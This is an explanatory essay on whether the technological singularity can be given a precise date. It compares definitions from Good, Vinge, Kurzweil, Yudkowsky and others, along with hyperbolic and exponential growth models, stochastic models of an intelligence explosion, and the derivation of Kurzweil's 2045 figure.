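# Can the Singularity Be Given a Precise Date?

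## What is the singularity, and what kinds of event does the word cover?

The singularity, or technological singularity, is a predicted break in history that greater-than-human intelligence would cause. Most people who predict it expect artificial intelligence (AI) to bring it about, though some look to enhanced human brains or a merger of people with machines. The idea took shape in the middle of the twentieth century, and its proponents soon began to predict when it would happen. Predictions have placed it before 2000, between 2005 and 2030, and in 2045. In 2026 the heads of several technology companies announced that it had begun. The dates differ partly because forecasters disagree about how fast machines will improve, and partly because they are dating different events.

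Several related terms are distinct from the singularity. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, though its exact definition is disputed. In *Making AI Inevitable*, a study of the assumptions behind AI forecasts, Fisher and Severini (2025) require only that a system match or surpass people over a range of tasks. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose forecasts did much to make the singularity famous, requires that it perform any cognitive task that an educated person can. He restated that definition in a message that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published in *Clarification from Ray Kurzweil* (2024), and added that writing as well as the best human poets is a higher standard, which might take longer to reach. A system could meet Fisher and Severini's definition years before it met Kurzweil's. Superintelligence is intelligence far beyond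 the human level. Recursive self-improvement is AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems, and an intelligence explosion is the rapid growth in machine intelligence that could result.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Forecasts of this kind are older than the word. Fisher and Severini recount that the American historian Henry Adams proposed a "Law of Acceleration" in 1904, based on the doubling rate of coal extraction, and later extended it to human thought. In 1909 he predicted that the rate of progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

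Ulam (1958) used the word in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of his friend and fellow mathematician. He recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be "approaching some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as before. Ulam described the conversation in one sentence, without giving its year or mentioning thinking machines. Mathematicians use the word for a point at which a function breaks down, as 1/x does at x = 0. Physicists use it for the centre of a black hole, where the equations that describe spacetime stop making sense; the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future compares this to dividing by zero.

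In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for the singularity. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He also thought the step from human level to ultraintelligence would be short, guessing that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

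Good's word "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that designs better than people do will produce better machines than people would have, but the definition does not settle whether it can improve on itself, and by a large enough step to keep the process going. Good did present his conclusions as chiefly opinion, including his judgment that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century.

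Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science fiction writer, used the word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, in a 1983 magazine piece and at greater length in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In the later paper, he told a NASA symposium that superhuman intelligence was imminent. It might take the form of a computer that is "awake", a large network that wakes up together with its users, an interface so intimate that its users count as superhuman, or a biologically improved human brain. Vinge knew of von Neumann's remark but thought it concerned ordinary progress. He considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get only "a glut of technical riches". He still held this view in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, where he described the transition as the development of creativity and intellect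 surpassing those of present-day humans.

The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that, for thirty years, AI enthusiasts had been promising results within the next thirty. The deadline in such a promise moves each time someone repeats it, so Vinge named calendar years, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. But his paper contains two deadlines. In the abstract, he predicts that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence will exist within thirty years, or by 2023, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. In the main text, he allows until 2030 for the creation itself.

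Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the idea its largest audience and its best-known year, 2045, which he derived from the projected growth of computing power. He argues from a "law of accelerating returns", which holds that each technology improves quickly and then levels off, but new ones keep taking over, so that overall progress is exponential. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his explanation that most people fail to see this coming because they assume the present rate of progress will continue. According to Fisher and Severini, the singularity that Kurzweil places in the mid-2040s is the fusion of human and artificial intelligence. Good's ultraintelligent machine, by contrast, remains separate from the humans who made it and surpasses them.

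### Yudkowsky's three senses

By 2007 the word had so many uses that Yudkowsky (2007), a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, sorted them into three "schools". Each has a modest core claim and a strong one, and the strong claims are the ones that matter for dates. The core claim of the accelerating change school is that technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change next. The second school is about the limit on prediction, which Yudkowsky calls the event horizon. Its core claim is that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that something smarter will make a future different in kind. The core claim of the intelligence explosion school is Good's, that smarter minds can design smarter minds.

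| Sense | Strong claim | Advocates | A date would mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology follows smooth curves, so its milestones are predictable | Kurzweil, John Smart | The moment a curve reaches a chosen level |
| Limit on prediction | Nobody can foresee what follows the creation of smarter-than-human minds | Vinge | The edge of an observer's foresight |
| Intelligence explosion | Each gain in intelligence triggers more than one further gain of similar size | Good, Yudkowsky | The start of a process |

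If the singularity means accelerating change, its date depends on which level of computing power is chosen as the threshold. It could be reached when a computer matches one human brain, or when all computers together match all human brains. Both are legitimate points on the same curve, but they can be decades apart.

The limit on prediction has no single date, because it depends on who is predicting, when they do it and what they want to know. Yudkowsky illustrates the limit with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. To know where it would move, you would have to play at its level, but a spectator who cannot guess its next move may still predict, correctly, that it will win. Vinge drew his evidence from his fellow science fiction writers, who had once been able to put the unknowable millions of years ahead but now found that their most careful extrapolations ran into it soon. Comparing the limit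 to a black hole is misleading, because a black hole's event horizon lies at a definite radius, while the limit moves with the observer, like the horizon at sea. One can fix a date by tying the limit to the first superhuman mind, but that is the date when the mind is built.

An intelligence explosion looks more promising. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each fission triggers more than one further fission on average. That threshold is precise, and physicists can date the first controlled, self-sustaining chain reaction to 2 December 1942 because they had instruments that detected the neutrons. But there is no agreed unit for an improvement in intelligence, so nobody can yet count how many further improvements each one triggers.

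There may also be more than one threshold. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes explosions by the feedback loop that drives them. AI might need to improve only software, or chip design as well, or chip production too. The software loop has the shortest delays, and the production loop has the longest because it requires new factories. Each type of explosion could therefore start in a different year. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *What are the differences between a singularity...*, notes that recursive self-improvement could begin gradually, and that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff.

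Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three senses together. He wrote that the core claims support one another but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. For example, a forecaster might predict the state of the world in 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong claim about prediction, which says that nobody can predict what smarter minds will do. It also contradicts the strong claim about an explosion, because human engineers produced the past trend at human speed, and once machines do the research, progress should run at the speed of transistors. Yudkowsky does not explain how the strong claims about prediction and an explosion conflict with each other, but they do because saying that an explosion will quickly lead to superintelligence is itself a prediction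 about what happens after smarter-than-human AI arrives.

This matters because forecasters can calculate a year from a smooth curve, but on the other two views the curve becomes unreliable at the point they want to date. Kurzweil's forecasts fall on either side of that point, with AGI by 2029 and the singularity in 2045. If AGI sets off the kind of explosion Yudkowsky describes, another sixteen years on the old curve seems far too long. If it doesn't, 2045 is just the year the curve reaches a certain level. Kurzweil's defenders could answer that factories take years to build however clever their designers are, but this assumes that Forethought's slowest loop sets the pace.

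### Sandberg's longer list

In *An overview of models of technological singularity*, Sandberg (2009) found nine meanings of the word in the literature and noted that even Vinge's essay uses several of them. The list includes Yudkowsky's three, which Sandberg treats as the major groupings. The list also includes self-improving technology in general, where better tools speed up the making of better tools, and the emergence of superintelligence, whether or not an intelligence explosion follows.

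Superintelligence could emerge without any acceleration. In one model that Sandberg describes, human intelligence stays at a constant level X while machine intelligence grows linearly, Y(t) = a + bt. The date of the singularity in this model is when the two lines cross, at t = (X − a)/b. Machines improve at the same rate before and after that date. People may still experience a sudden leap, because they are poor at telling apart minds well below their own and much better at it near the human level. The machines' apparent intelligence might then grow like e^(a+bt), which looks flat for a long time and then rises steeply.

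The other four meanings move further from Good and Vinge:

- A phase transition is a shift to a new form of organisation, as when single cells became multicellular animals. Sandberg notes that without a detailed model of the parts, the transition is undefined.
- A complexity disaster is a crisis that growing interconnection brings on, after which the old dynamics cannot continue.
- An inflexion point is the moment at which progress stops accelerating and begins to slow.
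- Infinite progress means a rate of progress that reaches infinity in finite time. Few people, if any, find this plausible, according to Sandberg.

The inflexion point is an odd thing to call a singularity, since it marks the beginning of the slowdown. Unlike most of the other events the word covers, it has an exact location on its curve. Yudkowsky still dismissed it, arguing that a definition without premises and consequences gives nobody a reason to care about the moment it picks out.

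Sandberg adds that a singularity might be local, with one system or small group pulling ahead, or global, with the whole economy changing. It might happen on the timescale of computers, of people or of history. Writers also disagree about whether the moment, its uniqueness, the process or the long trend is most important.

### Does the word have a common core?

Eden reached a similar conclusion in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016), after several years of conferences and an edited volume on the subject. Accounts disagree on the causes and consequences of a singularity, on its timescale, on whether the resulting superintelligence is a machine or a descendant of ours, on whether it is an event or a period, and on whether there have been earlier ones. Estimates of its duration range from a few hours to several decades. Eden admits that disagreement on such basic questions casts doubt on whether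 the notion is coherent.

Eden answers that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share three elements: acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This is useful, but it does little to help date the event. Acceleration is a trend and doesn't happen at a single moment. Superintelligence needs a threshold, which Eden describes as the level at which IQ tests and other traditional measures become meaningless, and that leaves no scale for locating it. Discontinuity should supply a moment, but Eden explains it by the event horizon, the point past which people cannot foresee events, so the date again depends on the observer. The physicist Eric Chaisson, whom Eden discusses as a critic, accepts acceleration and superintelligence but sees no reason, on a cosmic scale, to rank the coming step above earlier ones. He therefore rejects discontinuity, which leaves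 no break to date.

Eden also concedes that the term could still mean either a singularity of artificial minds, which those who predict it mostly fear, or one of enhanced humans, which they mostly welcome. The computer scientist Grady Booch, in an exchange with Marcus published as Marcus's *AGI will not happen in your lifetime*, says the term is so imprecise, and carries so much emotional and historical baggage, that it is hard to discuss rationally. He also remarks on the "alarming precision" with which some colleagues predict it for 2045. His second point is stronger, because people can discuss an imprecise term rationally once they say which sense they mean, as Yudkowsky and Sandberg did. Giving a precise year for an imprecise event is harder to defend, because the year suggests that someone has already specified the event.

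### Ambiguity, vagueness and uncertainty

A date can fail for different reasons, and they call for different repairs.

A term is ambiguous when it has several meanings, each of which may have its own date. For example, meteorologists start the northern summer on 1 June, while astronomers start it at the solstice about three weeks later. Both dates are precise, and people need only say which summer they mean. Much of the disagreement over whether the singularity is a superhuman machine or a fusion of humans and machines is of this kind.

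A term is vague when it has one meaning but no sharp boundary. Historians broadly agree on what the Industrial Revolution was, but even with a complete record of every mill and steam engine in Britain, they could not find the day it started, because there was no such day. They could stipulate one, such as the date of a particular patent, but it would be somewhat arbitrary, though exact. "Far surpass" in Good's definition is vague in this way, and so is the start of recursive self-improvement if it happens gradually.

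A date is uncertain when the event is well defined but nobody knows when it will happen. Seismographs will record the next magnitude 8 earthquake in California to the second, but nobody can predict the day. Evidence can reduce this kind of uncertainty, and an honest forecast gives a range or a probability. Vinge reports an example from an August 1992 workshop on how to build a thinking machine. Some participants thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's raw power, while others suspected the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, the first gap closes in about 20 years and the second in about 66. The participants disagreed about a quantity that better neuroscience could in principle determine.

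Forecasts of the singularity usually have all of these problems, and giving a range of years fixes only the last. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 expresses his uncertainty well, but a reader in 2029 could not use it to decide whether a given machine counts as superhuman.

The main published dates refer to different events. In 1988, for example, the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast when the hardware for human-level AI would arrive, and ten years later he forecast when the intelligence itself would arrive.

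| Author | Date given | What the author meant to date |
|---|---|---|
| Adams (1909) | By 2025 | The rate of progress becoming effectively vertical |
| Good | Before the end of the twentieth century, more probably than not | The building of the first ultraintelligent machine |
| Moravec (1988) | Before 2010 | Computing power sufficient for human-level AI |
| Vinge | 2005 to 2030 | The creation of greater-than-human intelligence, by any route |
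| Moravec (1998) | 2040 and 2050 | Human-level AI, then intelligence far beyond it |
| Kurzweil (2005) | 2045 | The fusion of human and machine intelligence |

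## When can a growth curve give an exact date?

The forecasts in the table above give years, but von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) gave an exact day. In *Doomsday*, they fitted a formula to the growth of world population and found that the formula reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. They did not discuss intelligent machines, but researchers now use the same kind of equation to model an intelligence explosion, and it has the same weaknesses there.

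### The population formula of 1960

Biologists often assume that growth slows as a population gets larger, because its members compete for food and space. Von Foerster and colleagues thought that people might be an exception. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might be better at protecting its members from hunger and other dangers. They therefore assumed that the growth rate per person rises with the number of people. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and chose the constants that fitted them best:

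N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The exponent is so close to 1 that the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. The formula typically differs from population estimates by about 7 per cent. For 1693, with 333.87 years left, the formula gives 568 million people, while *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) puts the population at about 580 million.

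At t = 2026.87 the denominator is zero and the population is infinite. This is in the middle of November 2026, but a date given to two decimal places can't single out the 13th, since a hundredth of a year is more than three and a half days. According to Yakovenko, the choice of day was a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The 1960 paper gives a margin of error of 5.5 years either way, which is an eleven-year range from the middle of 2021 to the middle of 2032.

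Von Foerster and colleagues took the formula itself more seriously. They calculated that Charlemagne, with the evidence available to him, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They also expected technology to keep up with population growth, as it had for a hundred generations, and wrote that our great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

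Under the formula, most of the crowding would come at the very end. The population would be 179 billion one year before the date, and it would reach one person per square metre of land only about eleven hours before becoming infinite.

Nothing like this was happening as the day approached. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) uses the United Nations' median projection of about 8.23 billion people in 2025 and estimates growth of about 0.88 per cent a year, which gives about 8.3 billion people in 2026. The formula was already badly wrong by the middle of 2023, for which it gives 54 billion people, while the World Bank figure that Yakovenko uses is 8.06 billion.

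### Why the population fit failed

The 1960 formula describes a hyperbola, which is hard to tell from other steep curves on an ordinary graph, so Yakovenko plots 1/N instead. If N is a constant divided by the years remaining until the singularity, 1/N falls in a straight line and reaches zero on that date, so anyone can check the fit with a ruler. He finds a straight line only from about 1700 to 2000, and extending it to zero gives 2030.

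Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, which if extended would have put the singularity in 3130. Yakovenko attributes the switch to faster growth to the Industrial Revolution and the mass use of fossil fuels. If he is right, the claim about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I looks doubtful, because the growth that led towards the 2020s had not started in their time.

Since 2000 the population has grown more slowly than it would have on the hyperbola. Yakovenko explains this using what he calls the growth time, the time in which the population would multiply by about 2.7 if it kept growing at its current rate. On a hyperbola, the growth time equals the number of years left before the singularity, so it would have to fall to one year when the singularity was one year away. He argues that the pattern had to break once the growth time became comparable with a human life. In his own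 fit, it never falls below 64 years.

This is a good reason to expect the formula to fail eventually, but it doesn't explain the mechanism. Yakovenko reaches it by analogy with turbulence in fluids and does not model how many children people choose to have. He also replaces the old date with a new one. His formula turns the infinity into a peak, which must fall in the same year, so he predicts that population will reach a maximum of 8.23 billion in 2030 and then decline. The United Nations expects the peak in the mid-2080s. It estimates that population already reached 8.23 billion in 2025 and is still growing by tens of millions a year. The World Bank figures he used are slightly lower, so the comparison isn't exact, but his peak looks too early.

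Even while a hyperbola fitted population growth, the data did not determine the date of the singularity. Yakovenko describes a 2001 analysis in which Johansen and Sornette tried singularities in 2030, 2040 and 2050 against the population record up to 2000. They could fit all three by adjusting the exponent slightly, from 0.88 to 1.14. Yakovenko rules out the later two partly with data from after 2000, when the population had already stopped following the curve.

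### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether a curve reaches infinity on a particular date depends on how its speed changes with its height. Let A be the quantity that grows, A₀ its value at the start, and dA/dt its speed. In exponential growth, the speed is proportional to A:

dA/dt = kA, which gives A = A₀e^(kt)

The doubling time is always ln 2 / k, or about 0.69/k, and A is finite on every date. No date on the curve is special, since even the "knee" moves when the scale of the graph changes.

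Now suppose that doubling A makes it grow four times as fast, so that dA/dt = kA². Dividing by A² and adding up the changes from the start gives

1/A₀ − 1/A = kt, and therefore A = A₀ / (1 − kA₀t)

The bottom of this fraction reaches zero at t* = 1/(kA₀). This is hyperbolic growth, and t* is its finite-time singularity. The 1960 formula has almost exactly this form, with N raised to the power 2.01.

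The table compares the two equations for A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1, with time in years. Both curves start at the same height and with the same slope.

| Years | Exponential, dA/dt = 0.1A | Hyperbolic, dA/dt = 0.1A² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 9.99 | 2.72 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 2.72 | Infinite |

The exponential doubles every 6.9 years. The hyperbola takes 5 years to double, then 2.5, then 1.25, and so on, and these infinitely many intervals add up to 10 years. After that, its formula gives negative numbers, which are meaningless for a population or a computer.

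A hyperbola is therefore one of the few curves that give a date without anyone choosing a threshold. But the date is only as accurate as the estimates of the constants. If k were 0.11, the singularity would come after 9.1 years, about eleven months earlier. The exponent matters even more. For dA/dt = kA^(1+ε), where ε is the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1, the singularity comes at t* = 1/(εkA₀^ε). With the original values of k and A₀, it comes after 10 years if ε is 1, after 100 years if ε is 0.1, and after 1,000 years if ε is 0.01. If ε is zero, it never comes. So a small error in the exponent could move the date by centuries, or give a date for a singularity that would never happen.

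The computer scientist Walsh (2016) makes this distinction in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, where he calls it a mathematical quibble. The function 1/(1 − t) has a singularity at t = 1, but 2^t has none, and many proponents of a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. He is right, and the distinction matters to anyone who wants a date. A forecaster can still use an exponential curve to predict when machines will reach some level of ability, but has to choose the level.

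Walsh also objects that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on how it is measured. If a system scores 10, 100 and 1,000 in successive years, its growth is exponential, but the logarithms of those scores are 1, 2 and 3, which is linear growth. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the usual Elo scale, which is logarithmic. The same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

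This objection is weaker against hyperbolic growth, because if A reaches infinity at t*, so does its logarithm. But Ord shows that some changes of scale remove the infinity. Suppose an AI system makes an error in one task out of ten, then in one out of a hundred, and finally in none. The average number of tasks between errors goes from 10 to 100 to infinity, while the success rate only goes from 90 to 99 to 100 per cent. A system could become perfectly reliable on a set of tasks without being superhuman at anything else.

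Ord raises this problem for a widely used measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR reports the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a system can complete with a given reliability. This "time horizon" could in theory become infinite because a system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test, though it might still be poor at creative work or at learning from few examples. Fitting a hyperbola to time horizons could therefore give a date for something much narrower than the singularity.

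### Faster than exponential but never infinite

In the equations above, any exponent greater than 1 leads to infinity in finite time. It is tempting to conclude that growth must either be exponential or have a date, but Ord shows that there are other possibilities. His simplest example is

dA/dt = A log A

We can tell whether a quantity A reaches infinity in finite time by adding up the time it takes to grow through each small step. A step of size dA takes dA divided by the growth rate at that value of A. If the growth rate is A², the step times shrink fast enough that their total is finite. If it is A log A, the total is infinite, so A never reaches infinity.

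The solution is A = A₀^(e^t), which eventually overtakes every exponential but is finite on every date. Starting from 10, A reaches about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two, and a 21-digit number after three.

Ord thinks this equation could describe AI research. If there are A AI researchers, and learning from one another makes each slightly more productive as A grows, in proportion to log A, then their combined output is proportional to A log A. Kurzweil defended the same equation for a similar reason in 2003. According to Ord, Kurzweil could not see how a finite world would yield unlimited knowledge or computation. So Kurzweil, the best-known advocate of the technological singularity, did not expect a mathematical one, which supports Walsh's remark about proponents.

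Ord admits that A log A by itself is a narrow exception. If each additional researcher makes the others slightly less useful, or ideas become harder to find, growth may fall below A log A. His main argument is about what he calls the generation time, which is how long one cycle of the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement takes. The equations so far assume that each improvement speeds up research immediately, but a new AI model can't help until someone has trained it.

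If each generation takes six months, there are twenty generations in ten years. Each multiplies ability by some finite number, so ability after ten years is finite, however large those numbers are. The same holds if generations get shorter but always last at least some minimum time, such as a day.

A finite date requires infinitely many generations before it, so the generation time must approach zero quickly enough for the total to be finite. Ord takes an example from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems doing the research that doubles computer speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the AI systems then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. If the generation times were instead 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, … years, they would still approach zero, but their sum would grow without limit,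 so there would be no finite date.

The improvements must also add up without limit. In an example from Walsh, each generation improves by only half as much as the one before, so a system that starts at 1 gains ½, then ¼, then ⅛, and never gets beyond 2. Ord proves that a step-by-step model of this kind has a singularity exactly when the generation times have a finite sum and the improvements do not. The improvements don't have to get larger, since adding 1 each time is enough if the generations shorten fast enough.

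Solomonoff's example no longer gives a date for infinite speed if a doubling can never take less than a month. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, but the sixth and all later ones take a full month each. From then on growth is exponential, so speed keeps rising but is always finite. On the date when the original model reaches infinity, computers are 64 times as fast as at the start, and a year later they are about 260,000 times as fast.

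Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can rewrite the software that manages its own work in seconds, but he expects such gains to run out soon if nothing else improves. Better training of the underlying model takes months, and developing a replacement for today's chip-making machines could take decades. He therefore expects an explosion, if there is one, to start as exponential growth at human speed, accelerate for a period, settle into faster exponential growth at machine speed, and finally level off.

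The 1960 formula fails for the same reason. It requires the population to double during the last two days before its predicted date, and again during the last day, but people take years to grow up and have children.

If the infinity in a hyperbolic model is not meant literally, the model cannot give an exact date. It must fail at some point before t*, but it cannot be used to calculate when. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes ability will become infinite, and says that modellers typically expect the formula to stop matching reality before t*. Physicists similarly treat singularities in their equations as signs that the model omits something that becomes important there. A hyperbola may still describe several years of AI progress better than an exponential does.

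Researchers cannot tell from a stretch of accelerating growth that the curve will reach a singularity on a particular date. Ord imagines that some measure of AI ability grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If this pattern continued, ability would grow roughly like e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than exponential but finite at every date. Whether a curve has a singularity depends on its whole future course, and researchers can observe only part of the curve.

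### Three dates from one doubling time

Even if one accepts a model that reaches infinity, its date may be less definite than it looks. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, a preprint from October 2026, examine a model in which AI systems do all the research on AI software. Better software means more research effort, which produces better software:

dA/dt = cA^1.39

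A is the quality of the software and c sets the initial speed. The growth exponent, which is the amount by which the exponent exceeds 1, is 0.39. It equals 1.40, an estimate of how much extra research effort speeds up progress, minus 1.01, an estimate of how fast new ideas become harder to find. Both estimates come from a September 2026 working paper by Chan and others. Because the growth exponent is positive, the curve reaches infinity.

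To calculate the date, they also need the initial speed, for which they use a doubling time of 4.5 months. But "doubling time" has at least three meanings on an accelerating curve.

| What "a doubling time of 4.5 months" means | Calculation | Infinity after |
|---|---|---|
| Software would double in 4.5 months if it kept gaining the same amount each month | 4.5 / 0.39 | 11.5 months |
| Software would double in 4.5 months if it kept growing by the same percentage each month | 4.5 / (0.39 × ln 2) | 16.7 months |
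| The first doubling really takes 4.5 months, and each later one takes 0.763 times as long as the one before | 4.5 / (1 − 0.763) | 19.0 months |

The three dates differ by up to seven and a half months, even though they rest on the same facts. They differ because the term is ambiguous, just as "summer" starts on different days for meteorologists and astronomers, and a clear definition removes the ambiguity. All three dates are also counted from the point when AI systems have completely taken over the research, so converting them to calendar dates would require knowing when that happens.

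Li and colleagues state that their numbers are illustrations, not forecasts of AI development. This caveat matters because their model leaves out limits on computing power and data and keeps the growth exponent constant.

### Why random progress gives a range of dates

The equation treats progress as a smooth flow, but researchers have ideas one at a time and can't schedule them. Li and colleagues therefore replace the flow with separate improvements that arrive at random. In their model, each improvement multiplies the software's quality by the same factor, and better software makes the next improvement likely to come sooner. Their results below use the second meaning of doubling time from the table above.

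| Size of each improvement | Average time to infinity | Range containing 90% of outcomes | Chance within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 months | 15.5 to 17.9 months | Practically zero |
| 10% | 17.0 months | 13.4 to 21.0 months | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 months | 9.7 to 31.9 months | 14% |
| 900% (a tenfold gain) | 25.2 months | 6.9 to 57.0 months | 20% |

If progress consists of many small steps, short and long waits largely cancel out, and the smooth equation estimates the date well. One long wait can delay the whole process if progress depends on a few breakthroughs instead. Randomness changes when the model reaches infinity, but not whether it does. The size of an improvement is a free parameter that nobody has measured directly, so nobody knows which row of the table to use.

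In this model, the range of likely dates narrows only in proportion to the time left. Each improvement shortens all later waits by the same factor, so the remaining process is a faster copy of the whole. For improvements that double the quality of the software, the average time left is always 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, and 90 per cent of outcomes lie between 2.1 and 7.1 times it. The latest likely date is therefore always more than three times as far away as the earliest. The range is about two to seven months when the expected doubling time is a month, and about two to seven weeks when it is a week.

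This also assumes that forecasters know the growth exponent, which they do not. Li and colleagues take the ratio of the two estimates, 1.40 to 1.01, which must exceed 1 for the curve to reach infinity. One published estimate puts this ratio between 0.727 and 2.094, with 90 per cent confidence. Li and colleagues turn that range into probabilities and find about a one in four chance that the curve never reaches infinity. If the curve does reach infinity, the median time for the smooth curve is 17.3 months, but there is a 15 per cent chance that it takes more than five years and a 7 per cent chance that it takes more than ten. The average time is infinite, because exponents barely above 1 push the date so far into the future, so a forecaster could report a median date but not an average one.

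### How early could anyone detect an explosion?

Perhaps governments and companies don't need to know the date in advance if they can recognise an explosion early enough to respond. Li and colleagues test this with an idealised observer who sees each improvement and knows exactly when it arrived. The observer also knows how often improvements come in ordinary times, and how much each would speed up the next in an explosion. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer must decide whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5 per cent chance of error either way.

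If each improvement raises the quality of the software by 1 per cent, the observer needs 130 of them. These take about 6.6 months on average, and about ten months remain before the curve reaches infinity. If each improvement doubles the quality, the observer needs nine, which take about 17.3 months and leave 1.7 months on average. With tenfold improvements, the observer needs five and has about eight days left.

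The random waits between improvements vary a lot even when progress is steady. Two short waits in a row may be luck rather than acceleration, so the observer needs a longer series to be sure. If each improvement is small, the observer can collect that series early in the explosion, but if each is large, the explosion is nearly over before there are enough improvements to judge.

Real observers would do worse because they don't see improvements directly. They see papers, experiments and new models, and have to guess which ones matter. Li and colleagues mention a recent example of how hard it is to count ideas. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by one of its internal models. A day later it withdrew three after someone found a sign error. The manuscripts fell into 372 families of related results, so even a correct count of manuscripts would not be a count of separate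 discoveries.

A real observer might also have information that the model leaves out, such as records of how companies use AI in their research, so the result does not prove that early detection is impossible. It does cast doubt on any plan to wait until the flow of results unmistakably accelerates, especially if progress comes in large jumps.

### The effect of choices and delays

The date in this model also depends on what people do. If they permanently assigned half of the AI researchers to other work, such as safety, the smooth curve would take about 2.6 times as long to reach infinity, increasing the time from 16.7 months to almost 44. If they assigned a growing share to other work, reaching 47 per cent when software was ten times as good as at the start and 85 per cent when it was a thousand times as good, growth would become exponential and the model would give no date.

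A delay has the same effect, even if nobody intends it. Li and colleagues include a fixed delay before an improvement starts to help with research, because developers must first train and release a new model. They prove that any such delay, however short, prevents the curve from reaching infinity. With a delay of three months, growth is still much faster than exponential, since the logarithm of A doubles about every 6.4 months. But the figures of 11.5, 16.7 and 19.0 months no longer hold, because they depend on every improvement taking effect immediately.

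This agrees with Ord's result about generation times, which he reached by a different route. Li and colleagues note that their proof does not cover systems in which some improvements take effect immediately and others take effect later. Ord would answer that the quick improvements soon run out unless the slow ones continue. That is plausible, but it is an engineering judgment that he does not prove. Ord suggests that governments could find out how short the loop is becoming by requiring the leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training a new model.

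## Where does Kurzweil's date of 2045 come from?

An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so Kurzweil had to choose how high his curve must rise before the singularity arrives. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he set the date at the year when newly built computers would have a billion times the computing power of all human brains. He accepts that nothing special happens to the curve in that year. The date is therefore only as reliable as his estimates of the brain's computing power and of computer prices, and his reason for choosing a billion.

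### The calculation

Kurzweil measures brains in calculations per second. He takes parts of the nervous system that researchers have imitated in software and scales up to the whole brain. Moravec's estimate uses one layer of the retina, which detects edges and movement ten million times a second. A computer needs about 100 instructions for each detection, or a billion instructions a second. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as that layer, so the whole brain would perform roughly 10¹⁴ calculations per second. A simulation of hearing leads to a similar figure, and one of the cerebellum leads to 10¹⁵. Kurzweil uses 10¹⁶ to be cautious. He also rounds the world's population up to ten billion, which gives 10²⁶ calculations per second for all human brains together.

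He then estimates how much computing power the world will buy in a year. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the steps, which come to this:

| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| World spending on computers in a year | $10¹² | $10¹² |
| Calculations per second added in a year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Compared with all human brains | Equal | A billion times as much |

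The multiplication is correct. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so in the mid-2040s it buys 10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second. In the book, $1,000 buys the power of all human brains, and the factor of a billion applies to all the computing the world buys that year. The last step is easy to misread as a prediction that $1,000 will buy a billion times the power of all human brains, which would require computers a billion times cheaper than Kurzweil predicted.

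AI Impacts points out that Kurzweil counts only the computers made in a year, although he wants to compare all existing machines with all existing brains. This hardly affects the date. If production doubles every year, all the computers ever made have at most twice the power of the latest year's output, so counting them all would make the date at most a year earlier.

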